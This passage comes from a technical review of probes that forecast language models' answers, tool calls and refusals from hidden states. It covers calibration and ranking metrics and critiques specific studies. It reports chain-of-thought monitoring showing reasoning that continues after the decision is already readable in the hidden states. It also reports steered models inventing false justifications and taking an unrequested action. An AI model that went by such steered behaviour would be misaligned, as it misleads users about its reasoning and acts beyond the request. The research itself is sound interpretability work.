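The base rate can also be too easy a reference to beat. If a test set mixes weather questions with arithmetic, a forecaster could use a separate base rate for each kind of request without looking at any hidden state. Siegert argues for using the best readily available fallback as the reference. His example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures and a related score for continuous quantities. When he replaced the long-run climate with a reference based on the previous year's temperature, the resolution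 fell from 0.079 to 0.043.

The split is hard to apply to probes because they rarely give two requests exactly the same probability. If each of the eight requests forms its own group, every observed frequency is 0 or 1. The calibration part is then 0.175 and the resolution 0.25, which would mean that recalibration could make the forecasts perfect. The usual solution is to group the forecasts into bins, but then the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score. With two bins they give 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875 instead of 0.175, and with four bins they give 0.1475. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two further terms make up the difference. One adds the variance of the forecasts within each bin, and the other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. With two bins, adding 0.0125 and subtracting 0.025 brings 0.1875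 back to 0.175.

Siegert's version avoids the problem by defining the calibration part as the drop in Brier score when the researcher recalibrates the forecasts, using whatever method suits the data. Doubling the halved forecasts lowers their score from 0.256 to 0.175, so poor calibration accounts for 0.081 of the original 0.256.

### How well a perfect forecaster would score

A probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 may be missing information in the hidden state, or the model's decisions may be partly random. Suppose half of the prompts have a 0.9 probability of ending in a call, the other half have a 0.1 probability, and a researcher runs each prompt once. A forecaster that outputs these exact probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The decomposition of the Brier score gives the same figure, because the calibration term is zero and the uncertainty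 of 0.25 minus the resolution of 0.16 is 0.09.

The forecaster's ROC-AUC is also below 1. A random request that led to a call has a 0.9 probability of coming from the high group, and a random request that did not has a 0.9 probability of coming from the low group. The forecaster therefore ranks 81% of such pairs correctly. In another 18%, both requests come from the same group, so they tie and the pair counts half. The remaining 1% are ranked in the wrong order. The ROC-AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, a limit that would be different for other propensities.

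| Propensities of the two halves | Highest expected ROC-AUC | Lowest expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

So a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 could already be predicting as well as possible. A probe that sees only the prompt may exceed these limits by luck on a small test set, but not in the long run. A probe that reads the chain of thought can exceed them because the model has by then sampled some of the tokens that settle its decision.

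Researchers can use repeated runs to estimate the lowest Brier score that any prompt-only forecaster could expect. If *K* runs of a prompt give an estimated propensity p̂, the estimate is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × *K*/(*K* − 1) over the prompts. The factor *K*/(*K* − 1) matters when there are few runs. Without it, an estimate from five runs would be a fifth too low on average. In Larsen's repeated tests of refusals, even a forecaster that predicted every prompt's majority label for Llama 3.1 8B would have been wrong on 7.5% of single runs. Researchers can reduce the effect of this randomness by comparing forecasts with the estimated propensity instead of one outcome, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for success rates.

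### Small test sets

A ROC-AUC from a finite test set also has a sampling error. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error, the typical distance between the measured value and the one an unlimited test set would give. Writing *A* for the ROC-AUC,

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}.

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random requests with a call both rank above a random request without one. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random request with a call ranks above two random requests without one. The formula needs both terms because the pairs are not independent. If a request with a call has an unusually low score, every pair it belongs to is more likely to be misranked. Researchers can estimate both chances from the data or use the approximations *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). Hanley and McNeil derive these from one particular distribution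 of scores and find them slightly conservative for high values of *A*.

For the eight requests, the standard error is 0.16. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 0.49 to an impossible 1.13. An interval like that shows that the sample is too small for a symmetric interval, and that the result is compatible with guessing. The same ROC-AUC of 0.8125 on larger test sets has these standard errors:

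| Requests with a call | Requests without | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.059 |

The 1,000 requests in the last row give a less precise result than the 100 in the second row, because only 20 of the 1,000 led to a call. When a decision is rare, the number of positive cases limits how precise the result can be.

Comparing two probes takes a lot of data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true ROC-AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, each probe needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases, even with a one-sided test. That figure assumes separate test sets. Two probes are usually tested on the same requests and do worse on the same ones, so their scores are correlated, and a comparison that accounts for this needs fewer cases. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating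 characteristic curves* (1983) provides the correction. All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not.

Small samples push ECE mostly upwards because its formula takes absolute values, whereas the sampling error of a ROC-AUC can go in either direction. Suppose 20 requests fall into a bin and the probe correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The number of calls will still rarely be exactly ten. The observed frequency typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.11, and the difference counts as a positive gap whether it is above or below, so gaps in different bins can't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average ECE is roughly as follows.

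| Test requests | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The correct value in every cell is 0. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect with a million simulated test sets of 200 cases each, using 15 bins and confidence scores modelled on those of an image classifier. The simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE was consistently well above 0. The paper found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated probes. ECE also favours probes whose forecasts vary little. A constant forecast of 0.5 uses a single bin, so with 200 requests and a base rate of one half its average ECE is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the equally well-calibrated forecaster in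 the table, whose forecasts are well spread.

Using very few bins doesn't solve the problem, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as they did in the two-bin calculation for the eight requests. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured a squared version of its ECE on 25,000 photographs. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

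The best number of bins therefore grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias and find the number of bins that minimises those bounds. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of cases, which gave less biased results than bins of equal width in their simulations. Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the forecasts on some of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest, so a poor fit makes the estimate too low instead of too high.

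Splitting the Brier score into components has the same problem. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that small samples inflate the calibration part and shrink the uncertainty part, and that no unbiased version of the split exists. The Brier score itself needs no bins and doesn't have this bias, which is a good reason to prefer it when a test set has only a hundred or so cases.

### Where the measures disagree

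*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports all three measures for several predictors, and no predictor is best on all of them. The paper's probe predicts whether irrelevant details in a physics problem will make the model less confident in the right answer, rather than predicting a decision or correctness.

Mishra and colleagues wrote families of four prompts that pose the same problem and differ in one detail that cannot affect the answer. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. The open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer of 36 joules in all four versions, but it assigned that answer a probability 2.8 times lower when the floor was 80 square metres than when it was 10. They call a family sensitive if the probability of the right answer falls by a factor of about 1.65 or more from the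 first version to any of the others. A family can be sensitive whether the model gets every version right, as here, or every version wrong.

The probe is a logistic regression on the layer-18 hidden state at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families, 70 of them sensitive, each time training on 134 families and predicting the one left out. They compared it with three other classifiers. The first uses only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The second uses nine simple measurements, such as that entropy and the length of the prompt, and the third combines these nine with the hidden state. The last column gives the share of sensitive families that each classifier misses at a threshold that flags 10% of the stable families.

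| Predictor | ROC-AUC | Brier score | ECE | Sensitive families missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine measurements | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Entropy only | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Hidden state | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Hidden state and nine measurements | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

Adding the nine measurements to the hidden state gave the highest ROC-AUC and also the highest ECE. The Brier score, which depends on both ranking and calibration, got worse. A constant forecast of the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.250 on these families. The hidden-state probe improves on that by 18%, and the combination by 10%.

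The gain in ranking, a ROC-AUC difference of 0.012 between two predictors, is very small compared with the uncertainty in the probe's ROC-AUC, even allowing for the fact that both predictors were tested on the same families. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the probe's ROC-AUC of 0.760 has a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.84. Mishra and colleagues got almost the same interval, 0.675 to 0.838, by repeatedly resampling whole families. Their comparison of the probe with entropy was also inconclusive, with a difference of 0.033 and an interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

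The combination's ECE of 0.171 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about twice the 0.09 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average with 135 cases spread evenly over ten bins. The other three predictors' values are not evidence of poor calibration, and the order among them means little. A separate run of the hidden-state probe gave 0.093 instead of 0.104. One plausible explanation for the combination's higher ECE is that fitting additional features to so few families made it overconfident. If so, recalibration might recover much of the loss.

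Mishra and colleagues write that the probe matches the entropy classifier "while adding calibrated probabilities before generation". The table gives little support for the quoted claim, since entropy has the lower ECE and is also available before generation. The probe's advantage is its lower Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214.

The probe may also rank new problems less well than its ROC-AUC suggests. Layer 18 was chosen as the best of 28, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. A related probe scored 0.820 on 15 families written later, but these were of two types, and it scored only 0.667 and 0.688 within each type. Most families of one type were sensitive and most of the other were not, so much of the pooled score came from telling the types apart. When Mishra and colleagues held out a whole area of physics at a time, the probe scored 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels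 averaged 0.734 rather than the expected 0.5 or so. That test therefore provides no evidence that the probe works on unfamiliar areas.

The entropy classifier did best for a system that flags problems at a fixed threshold. It missed 45 of the 70 sensitive families, while the hidden-state probe and the combination each missed 50. That lead is small, but entropy is also simpler to use because it needs only the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states.

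## What has been predicted before the model says it: answers, tool calls and refusals

Researchers have used probes to predict what a model's final answer will be, whether it will call a tool and whether it will refuse a request, before the model writes the decision. Most results come from open models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters, though one study covers DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

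### Yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. In the others, it judges whether a conclusion follows from a short description (of the order of three books on a shelf, for example), whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe uses the hidden state at the final colon to predict the answer the model eventually gives, right or wrong. They trained each probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

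The table compares the probes' scores with the benefit of reasoning, which is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Benefit of reasoning (percentage points) | ROC-AUC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Sport | 9.4 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

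The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helps most. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models work out the answer during the chain of thought, so the hidden states contain less information about it beforehand.

That explanation fits the order of the four tasks but not much else in the data. Reasoning helps almost as much on sport as on logical deduction, yet the average ROC-AUC is 0.91 on sport and 0.75 on logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the relationship is even reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points from reasoning, far more than any other model, and its answers were the easiest to predict, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest. The models sampled their responses at a temperature of 0.7, and Gemma 2 2B was right only 62% of the time, so some of its answers may have been close to random draws, which no probe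 can predict.

A second experiment tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses, replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis and let the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time. On logical deduction, the two smallest Qwen models reached the same answers every time without the reasoning, yet their probes scored only 0.71 and 0.69. A low score may therefore mean that the information is in a form that a difference-of-means probe can't detect at a single token, rather than that the model hasn't worked out the answer yet.

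Even when a probe scores highly, different reasoning can change the model's answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers when the researchers replaced the chain of thought with a subtly wrong one. The probe predicts what the model will answer after writing its own reasoning.

### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples. In about 57% of them the right action is to call a tool, and in the rest it is to answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the available tools can't help. Their second benchmark combines BFCL requests that match a tool with others that match none. The probes' labels are the actions the model took, which may differ from the ones the benchmarks mark as right.

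At the last position before the reasoning starts, the best layer's probe had a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. Tool calls were also highly predictable at this position in supplementary tests on GPT-OSS-20B.

The paper describes these results as detecting the decision with "very high confidence" and gives the ROC-AUC values as percentages. This wording is misleading, because ROC-AUC measures only how well the probe ranks requests that led to a call above those that didn't. A value of 0.95 doesn't mean that the probe assigns 95% probability to its predictions, or that 95% of them are correct. A probe that gave a probability of 0.51 to every request that led to a call and 0.50 to all the others would have a ROC-AUC of 1, though its predictions would be almost completely uncertain.

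Some of the probe's predictions in the paper are extreme. It put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992 when a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and at less than one in a hundred million when a user asked for an application's name and version. A logistic regression that separates its training examples almost perfectly tends to produce such probabilities whether or not they are justified, and the researchers report no calibration check.

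### Refusals

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) predicted refusals by four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them attempts to get around a model's safety training, and 6,750 benign prompts, many of which look dangerous but aren't. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers judged it to be one. Their probe reads the last layer at the first token of the chain of thought, one step after the pre-generation position.

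The probes' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 when harmful and benign prompts were scored separately, and from 0.897 to 0.971 when they were pooled. Pooling can raise a ROC-AUC because it adds easy comparisons between harmful and benign prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 benign ones, and a probe detects only whether a prompt is harmful or benign. Within each group, the probe gives every prompt the same score, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5. With the groups combined, 80% of the refusals get the high score but only 20% of the other responses do, so the ROC-AUC rises to 0.80, even though the probe still can't distinguish the harmful prompts the model refuses from those it answers.

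The models refused harmful prompts only somewhat more often than benign ones. The benign rates in this table come from 2,885 of the 6,750 prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | ROC-AUC, both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.971 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.949 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.897 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 |

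At these rates, a probe that detected only the pool would score between about 0.55 and 0.61. Pooling can therefore explain a small increase, but not why the scores are so high.

The same problem exists within each pool, because each pool combines several datasets. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the prompts from one benign dataset, 43% from another and 3% from a third. On those three datasets, a forecaster that used only the prompt's source would score about 0.67. The within-pool figures are better to quote, but they still partly reflect the ability to tell datasets apart.

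Ri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the first thinking token alone. It scored about 0.50 for two models, 0.52 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. The first token therefore carries little information about refusal, so the probe must be using information that the model took from the prompt. This control doesn't test whether a classifier given the prompt's text could predict refusals as well as the probe does.

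To see where the information appears, the researchers trained probes at 20 positions between the start of the user's request and the end of the prompt. In all four models, the probes did poorly over most of the request and improved sharply near the end.

### Whether the model needs a tool

Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool, meaning that it fails the task without one, rather than whether it will call one. Their benchmark, When2Tool, varies the difficulty of each kind of task. Calculations range from 235 × 48 to arithmetic with trillions, factual questions from the capital of France to invented places, and programming questions from `print(2+3)` to code with dozens of steps. On average, the six models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks without tools, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The probe uses the hidden states of the last prompt token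 from all layers together. After training on 900 tasks, it scored between 0.894 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.957 for Qwen3-14B on 2,250 new ones.

Pooling tasks of different difficulty raises some of these figures too. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overall ROC-AUC was 0.927, but within the easy, medium and hard tasks it was 0.892, 0.867 and 0.884. Part of the overall score comes from telling hard tasks from easy ones, which is often possible from the prompt alone because harder tasks have larger numbers and longer programs. Medium tasks are the most relevant to a real system because the models sometimes solve them and sometimes don't. Scores on these tasks ranged from 0.831 to 0.907, which is still good enough to be useful but doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*.

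On longer tasks that require three tool calls in a row, the range was wider, from 0.804 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.966 for Qwen3-4B.

### How the forecast changes during the reasoning

Tool calls become harder to predict early in the model's reasoning, then easier. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the probes' ROC-AUC dipped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The forecasts made before and after the reasoning agreed on over 80% of requests, and the later ones matched the model's action almost perfectly.

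Ri and colleagues found a similar dip for refusals. They measured how far apart the average hidden states of refusals and other responses are, relative to the variation within each group. In nine models, this separation was large at the first thinking token, small through the middle of the reasoning and large again at the end. In the middle of a sentence, a hidden state may mostly encode the next word, which would make the eventual decision harder to read from that one token, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the models waver.

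A probe can avoid this problem by reading many tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes, which combine hidden states across tokens and learn how much weight to give each one. The probes predicted which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would pick, at every stage of the chain of thought. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

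The attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all stages of the model's reasoning. A linear probe reading a single token reached 31.9%, not much better than the 28.2% of an attention probe trained on random labels. Linear probes did far better in the work on yes-or-no answers, probably because the task was easier. Those probes always read the same position, and "yes" meant the same thing throughout a task. With DeepSeek-R1, one linear probe was used at every position to predict a letter whose meaning changes with each question.

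Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut off the chain of thought and made the model answer immediately. They also used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor, giving it the unfinished text and asking which answer the first model had indicated. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. The probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a clear difference remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

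They call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in text after its answer can already be read from its hidden states. The measured gap between that point and when a monitor detects the answer in the text depends partly on the monitor. The monitor was told not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option, so it was bound to be late when a model reviewed the options before choosing. This delay shows that no preference had yet appeared in the text, but it doesn't show that the text served no purpose.

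The contrast between easy and hard questions is more convincing because it also appeared with forced answering, which needs no training. The probe's results alone would be weaker evidence, since it was trained only on MMLU-Redux questions and the change of dataset could explain its lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

The probes' accuracy also depended on model size. Across four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes' average accuracy on the MMLU-Redux questions rose from 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% for the one with 32 billion. For the smallest model, the probe was near chance at the start of the reasoning and improved mainly in the second half. A small model may have to work through questions that a large one can answer from memory.

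Even a confident forecast can change. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a Python 3 command. The probe gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's forecast switched to another option. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe started at 90% or higher and never fell below that level. Those responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden insights and corrections per step as the others.

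### Whether reasoning changes refusals

Ri and colleagues directly measured how much refusal still varies once reasoning is under way. They generated eight chains of thought for each prompt, cut each one at several points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a share *q* of the eight responses are refusals, the variance for that cut is 4*q*(1 − *q*). This is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. If a fair coin decided each response, the variance would average 0.875.

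After 20% of the thinking, the average variance was below 0.2 for every model. A variance of 0.2 is about what would result if each response had a 6% chance of going against the usual outcome. The researchers infer that later thinking rarely changes the decision, but low variance doesn't quite establish this. If all eight responses refused at the 20% cut and all eight complied at the end, the variance would be 0 at both points.

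For a more direct comparison, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 with it switched off. Depending on the model and the pool, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome either way. Where thinking changed the outcome, it mostly did so by making a model more or less willing to answer prompts in general. With thinking, three of the models complied more often with harmful and benign prompts alike, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

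The chains of thought can look more undecided than the outcome is. Between 15% and 34% of them switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about three-quarters of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled responses already had the same outcome.

### Pushing the model towards the other choice

Steering moves the hidden state along a probe's direction to test whether that direction affects the decision or merely correlates with it. If it merely correlates, the decision should not change. But any sufficiently large change to the hidden states can disrupt a model, so the experiment needs a comparison with other directions.

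Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. They compared this with pushes in random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers in every combination of model and task. But random pushes also had a sizeable effect, and at high strengths they often changed about half of the answers. The same would happen if the model could no longer reason about a yes-or-no question and just guessed. The probe's direction had the clearest advantage in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

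Steered models often invented a reason for the new answer. One claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which would make a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. The researchers argue that the coherent inventions show that steering changes the intended answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. Their data make this less convincing. Of the 200 steered responses whose classification they rechecked, 108 had originally been labeled as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, compared with 47 coherent inventions and 40 correct arguments with a wrong conclusion.

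Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls using the difference between the class means of hidden states taken before any reasoning. They tested 100 new requests in each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
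| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want to set the volume, and set it to 100.

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction that separates true from false statements in a logic dataset. This direction was about as long as the tool-call direction, but steering with it changed no decisions in any model or benchmark. That is strong evidence that the tool-call direction has a specific effect. The result doesn't show that the decision was made before the reasoning, because the steering continued while the model was writing, as it did in the experiments on yes-or-no answers. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning than without.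 Without a chain of thought, the strongest steering changed only 18% and 29% of its decisions on When2Call. Some of the effect seems to come through the reasoning, perhaps because the steering then acts on more tokens.

Steering can fail to change a decision even when the decision is easy to predict from hidden states. GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call were highly predictable, yet steering stopped only about one in ten tool calls, and tripling its strength made no real difference. Cox and colleagues found the same in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, where the probe for anachronisms scored above 0.9 but steering had barely more effect than steering in random directions.

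### Acting on the forecast

Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose whether the model's response would start with a sentence for or against using a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points across six models. Of the prompts they tried that had similar accuracy, the best cut calls by only 4.2%.

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. Qwen3-14B behaved as intended, with its calls falling from 2,211 to 1,227 and its accuracy from 93.7% to 92.4%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

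The probe contributed little to Llama-3.3-70B's gain. The model made 4,377 tool calls by default and about 2,900 with the added sentence. Raising the probe's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have changed the sentence for many tasks, but the number of calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. Apparently, the drop in calls came mostly from having any such sentence at the start of the response, whatever its content. When the researchers forced the format of the response instead, the same change in threshold cut the calls from 3,609 to 366. The threshold made a large difference for the Qwen models with either method, so their results are better evidence that the forecasts themselves are useful.

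The Llama results also show why a probe may be better than asking a model whether it needs a tool. When told to reason first about whether it needed one, Llama-3.1-8B described the calls it would make but almost never produced a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The probe still predicted whether a tool was needed with a ROC-AUC above 0.9.

Predicting the final answer can also shorten reasoning. Boppana and colleagues simulated a system that stops DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's probability for one option reaches a threshold, then uses that option as the answer. They scored these answers against the answer key. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, the system kept 97% of the model's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens.

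The paper's abstract gives different savings for "similar accuracy", up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably because the thresholds differ. In both sets of figures, stopping early saves more on the easier questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is imprecise because the test used only 157 questions, so a 3% loss is fewer than five questions.

### Easy cases and missing calibration

Forecasts made before the model reasons tend to be best when it needs little reasoning. Answers about anachronisms and social acceptability were almost perfectly predictable, and reasoning barely improved them. Answers to recall questions were readable early in large models, while answers to graduate-level science questions emerged gradually. Refusals fit this pattern too, since most stayed the same when thinking was switched off. These forecasts are therefore useful for skipping unnecessary reasoning,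 but less useful for early warning of a difficult decision.

The pattern has two possible explanations, which these experiments don't separate. The model may work out hard answers during the chain of thought, so the answer can't be read from the hidden states at the start. Hard questions may also produce less consistent answers, so even a perfect forecaster would score lower on them. Running each question several times would distinguish the two explanations.

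Most of these results measure ranking or accuracy, and only one of the five studies checks calibration. Cox and colleagues' scores are cosines, not probabilities. Ri and colleagues warn that a probe can rank responses well but be poorly calibrated, and they choose a threshold from the data instead of using 0.5. Sun and colleagues divide the probe's raw output by 2 before converting it to a probability, which pulls every forecast towards 0.5. They chose 2 for the range of trade-offs it allows and did not fit it to observed frequencies.

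Boppana and colleagues plot the probe's confidence against its accuracy, but give no ECE or Brier score. For DeepSeek-R1, confidence closely matched accuracy on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two matched on MMLU-Redux, where the probe was trained, but the probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. A system that stopped GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning when the probe's confidence was 90% would therefore be wrong more than 10% of the time on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

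## Does the probe read a decision or something that accompanies it?

A probe can predict from the end of the prompt that a model will call the weather tool even if the model hasn't yet decided to call it, because the probe can rely on anything that regularly accompanies a call.

On the umbrella question, the probe could be detecting the word the model is about to write. It could also be detecting the topic, since most requests about this afternoon's weather lead to a call. Or the hidden state could represent the question as one that needs live data, which makes a call likely but not certain.

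### The word about to be written

When a model weighs several options in its chain of thought, it names them as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name, so a probe for the final answer will score well whenever the next word happens to be the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training one probe to predict the option the model is about to name and another of the same kind, at the same token, to predict the option it eventually picks.

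Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to choose among about five options. They used correct responses in which the model named a wrong option before the right one, and read the hidden state just before the first wrong option. The two targets therefore always differed. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with guessing accuracy in brackets. Guessing is more accurate for the next option because it is never the right one, which leaves one fewer to choose from.

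| Model and task | Option about to be named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical-deduction result is weaker evidence, because only 61 responses met the original condition and the researchers had to include cases where the model had already named the right answer.

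The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance (0.182) sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

A probe can also miss information that is present, so Han and colleagues added the right option's representation to the hidden states at different strengths and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy at predicting the final answer was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth, 0.249 at a thirtieth and 0.221 with nothing added. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this kind, though the model might encode its answer in some other form.

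On exam questions the result was the opposite. The researchers trained probes that could read all the earlier tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and compared them with a baseline that always guessed the most common letter. At one of two layers, over 467 questions, the probe beat the baseline by 0.63 for the final answer but by only 0.23 for the next letter mentioned. The final answer is easier to predict because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter keeps changing. Still, the probe beat the baseline by 0.40 even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

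Han and colleagues could not tell why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between the experiments. They tried to test two models on both tasks with one method, but the probe for the next option did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. One exploratory result suggests that the model is not the main cause: Qwen3.5-4B, which showed the strongest next-word effect on the puzzles, also had a more readable final answer on the exam questions, at one of the two layers tested. A plausible explanation is that the model can often recall an exam answer at once but has to work out a puzzle, which would fit the earlier finding that answers to recall questions are readable early.

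When a probe forecasts a decision from the end of the prompt, the next word is a serious alternative explanation for its accuracy only if the response opens with the decision, as with a tool call or refusal made without reasoning. If a chain of thought comes first, the next word is usually an uninformative opening, and Ri and colleagues found that the first thinking token alone was little help in predicting refusal. The next word could much more easily explain the near-perfect scores that probes reach at the end of the reasoning.

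### What the text gives away

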